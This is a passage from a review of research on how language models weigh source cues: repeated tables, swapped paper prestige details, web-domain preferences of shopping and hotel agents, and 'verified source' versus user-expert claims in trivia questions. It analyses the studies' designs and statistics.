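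Schuster and colleagues also tried further training, but only on Gemma-3-4B. They kept the original model as a teacher and trained a copy on about 1,500 examples. The copy learned to match the teacher's probabilities on prompts without repetition, and to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice. They tested the copy on facts and sources that had not appeared in the training.

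In the version of the paper that Schuster and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, the training and the credibility instruction together cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. The corresponding figures in the early version were 99.8% and 88.8%. Even the lower figures are a large improvement over the instruction alone, but they come from one small model and from tables in which the repetition was exact.

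Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem here without any training. In a real search, the system would have to recognise that two differently worded pages make the same claim, then work out whether one copied the other. If they are independent, the second page is further evidence and should count. A model trained to disregard repeated tables might disregard that evidence too, and testing for this would require pages that agree because their authors checked the facts separately.

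## Research papers with exchanged prestige details

An academic paper's source labels include its authors, their institutions, the journal or conference that published it and its citation count. In September 2026, researchers tested whether changing these labels, while keeping the titles and abstracts the same, affects which papers language models recommend.

The experimenters wrote 250 questions, ten on each of 25 computer science topics. For each question, they gave a model ten real papers and asked it to recommend the one that best addressed the question, with a short justification. Each entry listed the paper's title, abstract, venue (the journal or conference) and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. A researcher's h-index is calculated like a journal's h5-index, but from all of that person's papers.

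Every question appeared in three conditions. The original condition showed each paper's true details. In the exchanged condition, high-prestige and low-prestige papers traded details. For a question about product reviews, a paper from NAACL, a leading conference on language technology, had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167. It traded details with a paper from a minor engineering venue that had 60 citations and a highest author h-index of 7. In the inflated condition, a middling paper received a more impressive record. One kept its venue, but its listed citations rose from 22 to 110 and its highest author h-index from 4 to 77.

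The test covered five small open models and three that the experimenters call frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), though newer models have since overtaken those three. Across all eight, 39.2% of recommendations changed when the experimenters swapped prestige details between papers, and 21.7% changed when they inflated those details.

| Model | Flip rate, exchanged | Flip rate, inflated | Difference (points) | Choice of inflated papers relative to chance |
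|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 10.0 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 13.2 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | 11.4 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 19.2 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 6.5 | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 27.7 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 22.8 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 28.0 | 1.10 |

These figures pool three versions of the prompt, two of which told the models to ignore prestige. With the neutral version alone, the flip rate after an exchange was 44.2% overall, 21.2% for GPT-5.4 and 73.6% for Llama.

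### Where the changed recommendations went

Changing the details could flip a recommendation whether a model prefers prestige or avoids it, so the experimenters combined each paper's details into a prestige score and checked whether the new choice scored higher. It did in 68.2% of flips after inflation, but in only 40.9% after an exchange.

The low second figure doesn't mean that the models avoided prestige. Suppose a model first recommends a well-known paper, A, which then trades details with an obscure one, B. The model might switch to B, or to a third paper, C, whose details haven't changed. C looks less prestigious than A did before the exchange but more prestigious than A does now. If the comparison uses A's earlier score, the switch to C counts against prestige, even though the model left A because A now looked obscure. The same method could exaggerate the 68.2%, because a paper given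 more prestigious details would count as middling when a model left it and as prestigious when a model switched to it.

Looking at which papers gained and lost recommendations overall is more informative. The tiers in the next table reflect the papers' true standing, regardless of the details the models saw.

| True tier | Original | Inflated | Exchanged | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
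| Top | 52.1% | 49.1% | 32.5% | 30% |
| Middle | 20.8% | 22.8% | 29.0% | 30% |
| Low | 11.8% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 20% |
| Recent papers | 15.3% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 20% |

Top papers fell by 19.6 percentage points when they lost their prestigious details, although their titles and abstracts stayed the same. This is the experiment's best evidence that the models favoured prestige. Middle-tier papers gained 8.2 points even though only top and bottom papers exchanged details, which suggests that models often chose a middle-tier paper instead of a demoted one.

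Inflation had a much weaker effect, raising the middle tier's share by 2 points. The models chose inflated papers 27.1% of the time, against 25.6% expected by chance, or 1.06 times as often. All three frontier models and Gemma 2 chose them less often than chance. Chance is a poor baseline, though, because middle-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates but received only 20.8% of the original recommendations. The inflated papers may therefore have started below chance and still gained.

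The 25.6% is also hard to reconcile with the design. If only one of the ten papers had inflated details, as the experimenters describe, chance would give 10%. The figure would make more sense if they had inflated two or three papers for a typical question.

### How many recommendations would have changed anyway?

The experimenters left the models on their default settings, under which the same prompt can produce different recommendations. They scheduled one run for each combination of model, question, condition and prompt version, for a total of 8 × 250 × 3 × 3 = 18,000 runs. They never reran the original prompts, so some of the flips may have been unrelated to the exchanged details.

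The size of this problem depends on how close the choice is. If a model recommends paper i with probability pᵢ, two independent runs of the same prompt disagree with probability

1 − Σ pᵢ².

If a model chooses one paper 70% of the time and three others 10% of the time each, two runs of the same prompt would produce different choices 48% of the time (1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)). An experimenter who changed a label that the model ignored would therefore still find a flip rate of 48%.

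A flip rate can also hide a real effect. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show that the expected flip rate for a yes-or-no decision is the sum of two terms. The first is how often two runs with the same label give different answers, averaged over the two labels, and the second is the square of the label effect. A label that moves the probability of "yes" by 10 percentage points therefore adds only one percentage point (0.1²) to the flip rate.

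They also measured how often models gave different answers to the same prompt. On medical decisions, Llama 3.1 8B's answers differed in 21.5% of pairs and Mistral 7B's in 9.5%. As in the prestige experiment, both models ran at the default settings of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Neither model's answers varied at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word. Choosing among ten papers allows more variation than a yes-or-no decision, so these rates could be higher for recommendations.

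In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to the commercial search tools ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Two answers to the same request named different first items 32% of the time, which is higher than any frontier model's flip rate after prestige details were exchanged. However, these tools could search the web again for each request, whereas the models in the prestige experiment had a fixed list of ten papers, so their recommendations probably varied less between identical requests.

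Random variation in the models' answers probably accounts for no more than the 21.7% of recommendations that changed after inflation, because changing a label can only add to the expected flip rate. If this rough limit also holds for the exchange, after which 39.2% of recommendations changed, at least 17.5 percentage points reflect the exchanged details. The limit could fail if the exchange also made the models less certain, for example by giving a highly relevant paper an obscure record.

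Comparing the two conditions also changes how the models rank. DeepSeek-R1 has a high flip rate after an exchange, but that rate is only 6.5 points above its rate after inflation. This is the smallest difference among the eight models, so much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent sensitivity to prestige may be noise.

The fall in top papers' share of recommendations is safer evidence, because random changes in single answers tend to cancel out in totals. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran its unchanged prompts, a check that the prestige experiment lacks. The reruns moved the models' average choices by 1.1 to 2.5 points, while the influences under study moved them by 12.3 to 17.7 points.

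Repeating the same prompt is an incomplete control, because any edit can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. A comparable control for research papers would exchange the details of two equally prestigious papers. If exchanging details between papers of unequal prestige changed more answers than this control, the excess would be due to the difference in prestige.

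The flip rate after an exchange also varied by topic, from 15.7% for attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarisation. Perhaps questions about summarisation more often had several good answers, which would let both prestige and chance affect the choice more.

### Which details mattered most

To find out which details the models relied on, the experimenters ran a pilot with three of the small models on five topics. Each model saw ten entries with the same title and abstract, so it could choose only by the other details or by position. The experimenters then fitted a statistical model to 15,000 observations of whether a language model recommended a given entry. The table shows how much the odds of a recommendation changed when one signal rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same. The last column gives the weights the experimenters used in their prestige score.

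| Signal | Coefficient | Change in odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | 0.216 | +24% | 0.353 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.164 | +18% | 0.292 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.099 | +10% | 0.187 |
| Citations | 0.091 | +10% | 0.137 |
| Affiliation | −0.026 | −3% | 0.031 |

Venue was the strongest single signal, but the two h-index measures have a combined weight of 0.479, so the authors' record may matter more than where they published. Affiliation had a very small negative effect, which appears as a small positive weight because the calculation ignores the sign.

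The five signals together explain little of the models' choices. The fit has a pseudo-R² of 0.033, where 0 means the signals don't improve the predictions. Position or chance may have decided many of these choices between identical texts.

The result for affiliation is compatible with *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025), although the experimenters say it contradicts that earlier study. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review ten papers under invented authors' names. The model gave lower quality scores in every field when the author was at one of two lesser-known universities instead of Harvard or Stanford. The study did not vary venues or h-indices, so the university was the main clue to the author's standing. A model that can see an author's h-index can rely less on the university.

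Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested the effects of an author's university and publication record on 252 papers submitted to ICLR. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed accepted papers, the author from the higher-ranked university received the better rating in 15.3% of comparisons and the author from the lower-ranked one in 6.2%, with ties in the rest. An author with 100 publications at top venues was rated higher than an author with none in more than 40% of comparisons. These results also suggest that an author's record matters more than the university, although 100 publications against none is an extreme contrast.

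Venue may matter less in other tasks. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) had seven models judge factual claims that came with a citation. Varying the venue's prestige over four levels had a negligible effect. Their models saw one citation at a time, whereas the models in the pilot compared ten entries side by side, and a famous conference may stand out only next to lesser ones. The value of a famous conference also depends on the subject, as Khan and colleagues found with medical and computing papers.

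### Telling the models to ignore prestige

The experimenters tried two instructions. In the mild one, they told the models not to consider the authors' fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. In the strong one, they told the models to ignore "all prestige signals", added venues to the list, and asked them to judge only the abstract.

| Instruction | Flip rate, exchanged | Justifications that mention prestige |
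|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction reduced flips by 12.9 points and mentions of prestige by 24.0 points. The experimenters call this difference a "say-do gap" and conclude that checking only what models write would underestimate their bias.

That advice is sound, but the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Both instructions also told the models what to write about, and the strong one asked for a justification based only on the research described in the abstract. Following that request would reduce mentions of prestige. Flips can't fall to zero if some are random. The strong instruction hardly changed the flip rate after inflation, which went from 21.8% to 21.0%, as expected if most of those flips were noise. Subtracting these rates from the flip rates after the exchange leaves 22.4 points without an instruction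 and 10.4 with the strong one. By this rough estimate, the strong instruction removed about half of the exchange's effect, compared with about three quarters of the mentions.

The count of mentions is also a loose measure because it includes words such as "recent" and "impactful", which may describe the research itself. Venue, the strongest signal in the pilot, accounted for less than 3% of the mentions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned prestige in its justifications about twice as often as GPT-5.4 (17.5% against 8.3%), but its flip rate was only slightly higher.

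A model can also have a preference that doesn't show in its final answer. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' test, Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same whole-number rating under both universities in 94.2% of comparisons. When they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, papers scored higher under the higher-ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. These percentages count even differences of a hundredth of a point, so they show that the preference was common but not that it was strong.

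The mild instruction seemed to backfire in the frontier models. Flip rates rose by 4.8 points for GPT-5.4, 4.4 for Gemini and 2.4 for Claude. The combined rise of 3.9 points was statistically significant, but none of the three was significant alone, and the experimenters claim an increase only for the group. Flip rates possibly rose because the mild instruction left out venues, so a model that disregarded the listed signals could have relied more on venue. Adding venues to the mild instruction without making it more emphatic would test this.

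The experimenters suggest that frontier models are less susceptible to prestige because they receive more extensive training after pretraining. As support, they cite GPT-4o-mini, a smaller commercial model whose flip rate of 37.6% was similar to those of the small open models. This shows that not all commercial models are resistant, but it doesn't show that the later training is the cause, because frontier models also differ in size and pretraining data. The experimenters acknowledge that they did not test the cause.

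Random variation may also explain part of the gap. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave the same answer at least nine times on 50% to 79% of the questions, depending on the temperature. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 94% to 98%. If frontier models are about as consistent as the larger model, they would have lower flip rates than small models even if prestige influenced both equally.

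## Web domains exchanged in real search results

In the prestige experiment, the researchers chose the ten papers a model would see. An agent that shops or books hotels for someone usually finds its own candidates by searching the web, and these differ in price, wording and quality as well as source site. Song and colleagues tested whether source preferences persist under those conditions. They gave twelve agent models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.6-Luna, 4,822 requests from existing benchmarks: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for scholarly papers.

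For each request, the agent wrote a query and received up to ten live results from the search service Tavily, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. The agent could select any number of results or search again, but it couldn't open the pages. Song and colleagues treated each result's web domain, such as walmart.com, as its source.

A different search service would have produced different lists. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that search engines built for agents return few results, often from a small number of domains, and that the domains differ between platforms. A model's preference for a site has no effect if the search doesn't return it.

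### Comparing like with like

Song and colleagues controlled for how well listings fit the requests and how high they appeared in the results, either of which might lead an agent to select Walmart's listings more often than eBay's.

To control for how well each result fit the user's requirements, the researchers had another language model check it against them, using only the title and extract with the site's name removed. The model agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. Suppose a user wants a blue, machine-washable shirt for under $50. Two listings that both mention machine washing, but neither colour nor price, form a matched pair. A listing that mentions only the colour doesn't match either of them, because it meets a different requirement.

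Experiments must control for position just as carefully. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page had a large effect on shopping agents' choices, and that the effect differed by model. In the hotel-booking tests in *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), five of 28 models chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore showed a list of ten results ten times, moving every result along by one place each time, so that each appeared once in every position. They could then compare, for example, how the agent treated the Amazon and Walmart listings when each was third.

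In each comparison, the agent can select only the Amazon listing, only the Walmart listing, both, or neither. Selecting both or neither counts as a tie.

### From comparisons to a preference score

Sites face different opponents, so averaging these outcomes for each site would be misleading. A shop whose listings mostly appeared alongside YouTube videos would look more popular than one that mostly competed with Walmart. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank players who haven't all played each other, corrects for this by giving each site a rating β and finding the ratings that best explain all the comparisons together.

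Song and colleagues used a version that allows ties. When site s meets site o, the probabilities of the three outcomes are proportional to

- exp(β_s) that the agent selects only the item from s,
- exp(β_o) that it selects only the item from o,
- ν exp((β_s + β_o)/2) that it treats them alike,

where a larger ν makes ties more common. The preference score τ is the probability of the first outcome minus the probability of the second when the opponent is an average site, whose rating is 0:

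τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν exp(β/2)).

For an invented site with β = 0.5 and ν = 2, exp(0.5) ≈ 1.649 and exp(0.25) ≈ 1.284, so

τ = 0.649 / (2.649 + 2.568) ≈ 0.124.

The agent would select only this site's item in about 32% of comparisons and only the average site's item in 19%, giving this site an advantage of about 12 percentage points. The other 49% would be ties.

A single rating per site is a simplification, since an agent might favor eBay for used cameras but not for shoes. Across pairs of sites, the ratings' predictions correlated with the observed results at 0.54 to 0.76, depending on the model and type of request.

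### Which sites the agents favoured

Song and colleagues call a site preferred if its rating is significantly above average and dispreferred if it is significantly below. The rest are neutral, which means only that the evidence didn't show a preference either way.

The scores cover the four most frequent sites in each of the three types of request, which makes 144 combinations of model and web domain. In 110 of them, the model had a preference or an aversion. The median score was +15 points for preferences and −18 for aversions. The table gives the range of scores across the twelve models.

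| Type of request | Site | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Amazon | −6 | +27 |
| Shopping | Walmart | +11 | +25 |
| Shopping | eBay | −18 | +23 |
| Shopping | Target | 0 | +12 |
| Hotels | Tripadvisor | −14 | +5 |
| Hotels | Facebook | −52 | −19 |
| Hotels | Expedia | −21 | −3 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 | +21 |
| Papers | arXiv | +16 | +34 |
| Papers | ScienceDirect | −1 | +18 |
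| Papers | OpenReview | +1 | +29 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 | −5 |

The models mostly agreed on which domains to prefer or avoid. Ten preferred Booking.com and none avoided it, while half avoided Expedia and none preferred it. The only exceptions were Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4-nano avoided and other models preferred.

Some of this avoidance is sensible. Most models avoided six of the 20 most frequent sites in the shopping results: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A video about a shirt can meet all of the user's listed requirements, which describe the shirt and not the page, but someone who wants to buy the shirt would rather have a shop. The same goes for a Facebook post about a hotel or a Medium article about a paper. The gap between Booking.com and Expedia is harder to explain this way, since people can book a hotel on either.

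Even for two booking sites, the score could reflect differences that the matching missed. For example, Kireyev found that 11 of 23 models preferred all five hotel chains he examined to independent hotels with similar prices, stars and reviews. Only seven did when he also accounted for the neighbourhood, so part of the apparent preference for chains was a preference for their locations. GPT-5.4's odds of choosing a Wyndham hotel over a comparable independent one fell from about 9:1 to about 3.4:1.

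### When the worse item wins

To see whether source preferences could outweigh a difference in quality, Song and colleagues paired results that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better result met. An inversion occurs when the agent selects the worse result and not the better one. The inversion rate is

inversions / comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

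Agents picked the worse result at a median rate of 68% when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a dispreferred site. With the sites reversed, the rate was 2%. When both sites were neutral, it was 19%, which gives a rough idea of how often agents pick the worse result for other reasons, such as a more detailed extract or a disagreement with the model that checked the requirements.

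Two features of the design make it hard to judge how much the large gap between 68% and 2% harms users. The checking model counted a requirement as met only if the title or extract showed it, so the "worse" shirt may well be blue even if its listing doesn't mention the colour. The dispreferred sites also include many that don't sell anything, so an agent that chooses a Walmart listing of a nearly perfect shirt over a YouTube video of the perfect one may be doing what the user wants.

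The rates by type of request fit this second explanation. When preferred sites were set against dispreferred ones, the median rate across models was about 82% in shopping, where most of the widely avoided sites weren't shops, and about 65% for both hotels and papers. In shopping, the median inversion rate was 35% when a preferred site had the worse item and a neutral site the better one, but 71% when a neutral site had the worse item and a dispreferred site the better one. The agents seem to have avoided certain pages more than they favored famous shops.

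Inversions don't show that the site's name caused the choice, either. A YouTube extract reads like a video description, so an agent could avoid it without seeing the address.

### Hiding and restoring the domains

Song and colleagues next replayed the saved search results to eleven of the models, leaving out Gemini because of its cost. In one condition, they removed the web addresses and replaced the sites' names in the text with "the website". In the next, they restored the addresses, and in the last, they restored the names as well.

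Restoring everything raised the average score of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered that of dispreferred sites by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models, restoring the addresses alone produced more than 80% of this change. Sites picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when retested, but that can't explain the effect of the addresses. The researchers classified the sites by their scores in the original runs, then ran both the hidden condition and the addresses-only condition afresh, so the tendency applies to both.

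Hiding the names weakened the agents' preferences but did not remove them. The remaining preferences could be a response to the content, or the agents could have recognised some sites from their text. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), models that read a product page with every name replaced still guessed the brand correctly 38% of the time. Recognition from a short extract is probably rarer, because those models read full pages and were asked to guess.

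### Exchanging the domains

Exchanging two names, unlike hiding them, removes no information and changes only which item carries which name. Song and colleagues took matched pairs of results, one from a preferred site and one from a dispreferred site. They masked the names in the text and showed only the domain, such as https://walmart.com/, under each result. They presented each pair with its true domains and with the domains exchanged, in both orders, and the model had to choose one result.

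The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models chose a result under the preferred domain than under the dispreferred one.

| Model | Shopping | Hotels | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 19.2 | 24.1 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.8 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
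| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 48.8 | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 58.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.7 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.4 | 6.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 | 5.9 | 8.8 |

All 36 effects are positive, and 33 are statistically significant. The other three are the hotel results for Llama-4-Scout, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini, which had only 15 hotel pairs. The largest effect was for Llama-4-Maverick, which chose a product 82% of the time under a preferred domain and 18% under a dispreferred one, with the same title and extract.

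Song and colleagues used domains that the same model had already favoured or avoided, so these figures don't estimate the effect of exchanging two domains picked at random. Most domains were neutral, including 154 of the 175 shopping sites they rated for Llama-4-Maverick. Exchanging two of those 154 would probably change far fewer choices.

The selection doesn't make the result circular, though, because the exchange shows that the domain itself contributed. If a site's score had come only from clearer titles or fuller extracts, moving its domain to another item would have had no effect.

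It is less clear that the models gave the domain too much weight. Many of the shopping pairs probably matched a shop with a social media site, so exchanging the domains would have made a shop's listing look like a Facebook post and vice versa. With the names masked, the domain was the clearest sign of the type of page. GPT-5.4-nano had the smallest effect in shopping and was the only model to avoid Amazon, so more of its pairs may have been between two shops. Separate figures for pairs of similar sites, such as Booking.com and Expedia, would show how much of the effect does not depend on the type of page.

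The exchange also forced a choice between two results, while the agents in the original searches could select both or neither. This is one reason the exchange's effects are much larger than the gain of about 6 points from restoring the names.

### Filling in a missing price

Some of the agents' reasoning suggests why a domain could matter even between shops. One request was for a Star Wars shirt under $50, and neither extract gave a price. The agent chose the Walmart listing over the eBay one, saying it was "more likely to have under-$50 pricing". The agent wrote this before choosing, but it may not be what decided the choice.

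Song and colleagues tested the idea on five models, again with one product from a preferred site and one from a dispreferred site. In one version, they added the same price, within the user's limit, to both products. In two others, they left the price out and added a sentence to the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's request), saying either that the web address "has no relation whatsoever to the product's price" or that the dispreferred retailer was usually cheap.

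The table shows how often each model chose the product from the preferred site in each version.

| Model | No change | Same price shown | Address unrelated to price | Other retailer usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
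| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Showing the price weakened the preference in every model, so assumptions about price seem to contribute to it. The effect varied widely, with the preferred site's share falling from 87.6% to 59.3% for Tulu but staying above 93% for Qwen. Adding a price may also have made some pages look more like shop listings, which would help a less preferred site for a reason unrelated to those assumptions.

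Telling the models that the address had no relation to price had almost no effect. This is unsurprising for Qwen and GPT-5.4-nano, because even showing them the price had made little difference. Tulu's result is puzzling, because it relied on assumptions about price more than the other models did. Perhaps it is easier for a model to replace an assumption than to drop one. "Walmart is cheap" is a common association, and an instruction not to use it gives the model nothing to use instead. The instruction is also false as a general claim, because some shops are cheaper than others.

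Calling the other retailer cheap reduced the preference in every model, but it may not have done so by correcting an assumption that the preferred retailer was cheaper. It reduced Qwen's preference by 22.5 points, eight times as much as showing the price did. If it had only corrected that assumption, its effect should have been about as small as that of showing equal prices. More likely, it gave the model a new reason to choose the other retailer, which outweighed its existing reasons. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method counteracts the preference rather than removing its cause. It also requires knowing in advance which retailer the model avoids, and the claim that this retailer is cheap may be untrue.

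### When a shop's reputation should fill the gap

A user who sets a $50 limit is better off if the agent uses what it knows about the shops to make a good guess at a missing price. Suppose 80% of shop A's listings for similar shirts are under $50, compared with 60% of shop B's. If two listings are otherwise equal and neither gives a price, the agent should choose shop A's every time.

The same guess should carry less weight when the listings differ. Suppose B's extract also confirms that the shirt is blue, A's gives no colour, and half of such shirts are blue. If colour and price are independent, A's shirt meets both requirements with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and B's with probability 1 × 0.6 = 60%, so the agent should choose B. Choosing A would be an inversion and a mistake, because A's somewhat better chance of meeting the price requirement doesn't make up for the doubt about its colour.

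A site's reputation is useful for judging what a listing leaves out, and only to the extent that it is accurate for that kind of product. If an extract already shows that a shirt is blue, the shop's general record adds nothing on that point. The agents' opinions of the sites did have some basis. Among the 20 most frequent sites for each model, preference scores correlated with how many of the users' requirements each site's results met, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78.

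An agent that can open the page does better to look up the price than to guess it. The agents in this study couldn't open pages, so the results may overstate how often agents have to guess in practice. An agent that can't find the price can still tell the user that it is assuming one.

Guessing from reputation also puts new sellers at a disadvantage, since they have none. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested this with one real skincare brand among nine invented ones. When all ten products had identical specifications, the models picked the real brand.

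Monaco and colleagues found a smaller effect with full product pages. They had four models rank five pages for each of 24 questions from the Italian market, and changed the brand, product name and web address on one page while keeping every other word. The page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real names than under invented ones. It ranked 0.19 places higher even under a less popular brand that didn't make the product than under an invented brand. Replacing this less popular brand with a much more popular one raised the page only another 0.05 places, which was not significant.

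This contrasts with the domain exchange because Monaco and colleagues chose brands by how often people searched for them on Google, not by whether the models already favoured them. The average effect between two known brands chosen this way was close to zero. The models could still have strong preferences for particular brands that cancel out in the average, if those preferences have little to do with popularity.

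### Label swaps on newer models

Monaco and colleagues published after Song and colleagues, but the models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, are no newer. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) also came out later but tested no newer models. It found that crediting an identical argument to a specialist made four recent models change their answers 2.0 percentage points more often. No published study yet seems to have swapped web domains in tests of models released since then.

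The closest experiment to exchanging domains in real search results is a test of filenames. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT", and collected 152 scores for every combination of model, document and filename.

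Average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but effects on single documents were sometimes much larger, up to 0.85 points for Claude. The direction also varied by document. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher when it was attributed to Chen rather than Sergey, but a book extract 0.35 points lower. Popov's study used only four documents, too few to show how common such reversals are.

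Filenames give little information about where a text was published, so these results don't show how the newest models would treat Walmart or Booking.com. Hagar came closer to a search setting by giving three GPT-6 models and three Claude models fixed lists of election articles. Each list had three articles each from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. With no stored information about the user, all six models favoured left-leaning publishers in their first three citations. That lean could come from the articles as easily as from the labels. Swapping the addresses within the same lists would separate the two effects.

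## The same wrong answer from a "verified source" and from the user

A model has to infer how reliable a source is from a web domain or filename. Kumar and Chopra instead used an explicit claim of reliability. They gave eight models a wrong answer to a trivia question, attributed it to either a "verified source" or a user claiming expertise, and compared how often the models accepted it.

Each question came with two possible answers, and the model replied in one short sentence. One question asked which planet the moon Ophelia orbits. The neutral prompt contained only the question and the options. The correct-source prompt added a note that according to "the verified source" the answer was Uranus, and the wrong-source prompt added the same note with Saturn as the answer.

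Kumar and Chopra counted a flip only when a model answered the neutral prompt correctly and then gave the wrong answer under the wrong-source prompt. This excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

The last column of the table compares how much the user's claim and the source's note each raised the share of wrong answers on a common set of 1,024 questions.

| Model | Wrong without a note | Correct answers overturned by the source | User's effect relative to the source's |
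|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% | similar |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% | none |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% | 1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% | neither had an effect |

Seven of the models gave up 45% to 88% of their correct answers, but Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly ever changed its answer. The scoring program could read only 77% of Gemini's replies both with and without the note, so unreadable replies probably don't explain the result.

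Firmer wording had more effect. Gemma-4 was wrong 10% of the time without a note, about 13% when "one source" suggested the wrong answer might be right, 21% when the note "strongly suggested" it, and 67% when it came from the verified source. All these notes named the same wrong answer, so mentioning it does not by itself explain the differences between them.

### Was it unreasonable to switch?

Switching to the wrong answer is an error, but following the source could still have been reasonable. With two possible answers, a model should switch whenever the source is more likely to be right than its own answer.

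By this rule, OLMo-3.1's high flip rate is weak evidence of a fault. It was wrong on 53% of the neutral prompts, no better than guessing between two options, so many of its "correct" answers were probably lucky guesses. Some other flips are harder to defend. Qwen3.5 correctly answered that the third colour of the Hungarian flag is green, but changed its answer to blue when the source note was added. If the model was nearly certain of the colour, only a nearly infallible source should have changed its answer.

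The experiment can't show how much a model should have trusted the "verified source", because the label doesn't show how accurate the source has been. It also doesn't measure how much a model trusts any named outlet. A model could follow every "verified source" and still treat Reuters and Breitbart alike, or ignore the word "verified" and distinguish sharply between the two outlets. Schuster and colleagues' ranking of invented source types is closer to a test of what a source's name suggests. An experimenter could connect the two kinds of test by attributing the same wrong answers to real outlets.

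### Why the source had more influence than the user

In the user version, the prompt ended with "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" followed by the wrong option. This claim barely affected GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, but the source note raised their share of wrong answers by 34.5 and 79.6 percentage points, respectively.

Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the comparison changed more than who made the claim. The source's note came before the question, and the user's claim came after it. This order probably made the models more likely to follow the user, because *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five models followed an authority's wrong claim more often when it came after the question. The wording probably made them more likely to follow the source, since the user hedged with "pretty sure" and the source's note had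 no hedge.

In a later test on three models, Kumar and Chopra gave the source and the user the same sentence and changed only a line identifying the speaker as a "verified expert source" or "user". The gap between source and user was smaller than with the more natural wording, falling from 86.5 to 38.9 points for GPT-OSS, from 58.8 to 26.5 for OLMo-3.1 and from 34.8 to 15.6 for Qwen3.5. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the wording, but a substantial gap remained.

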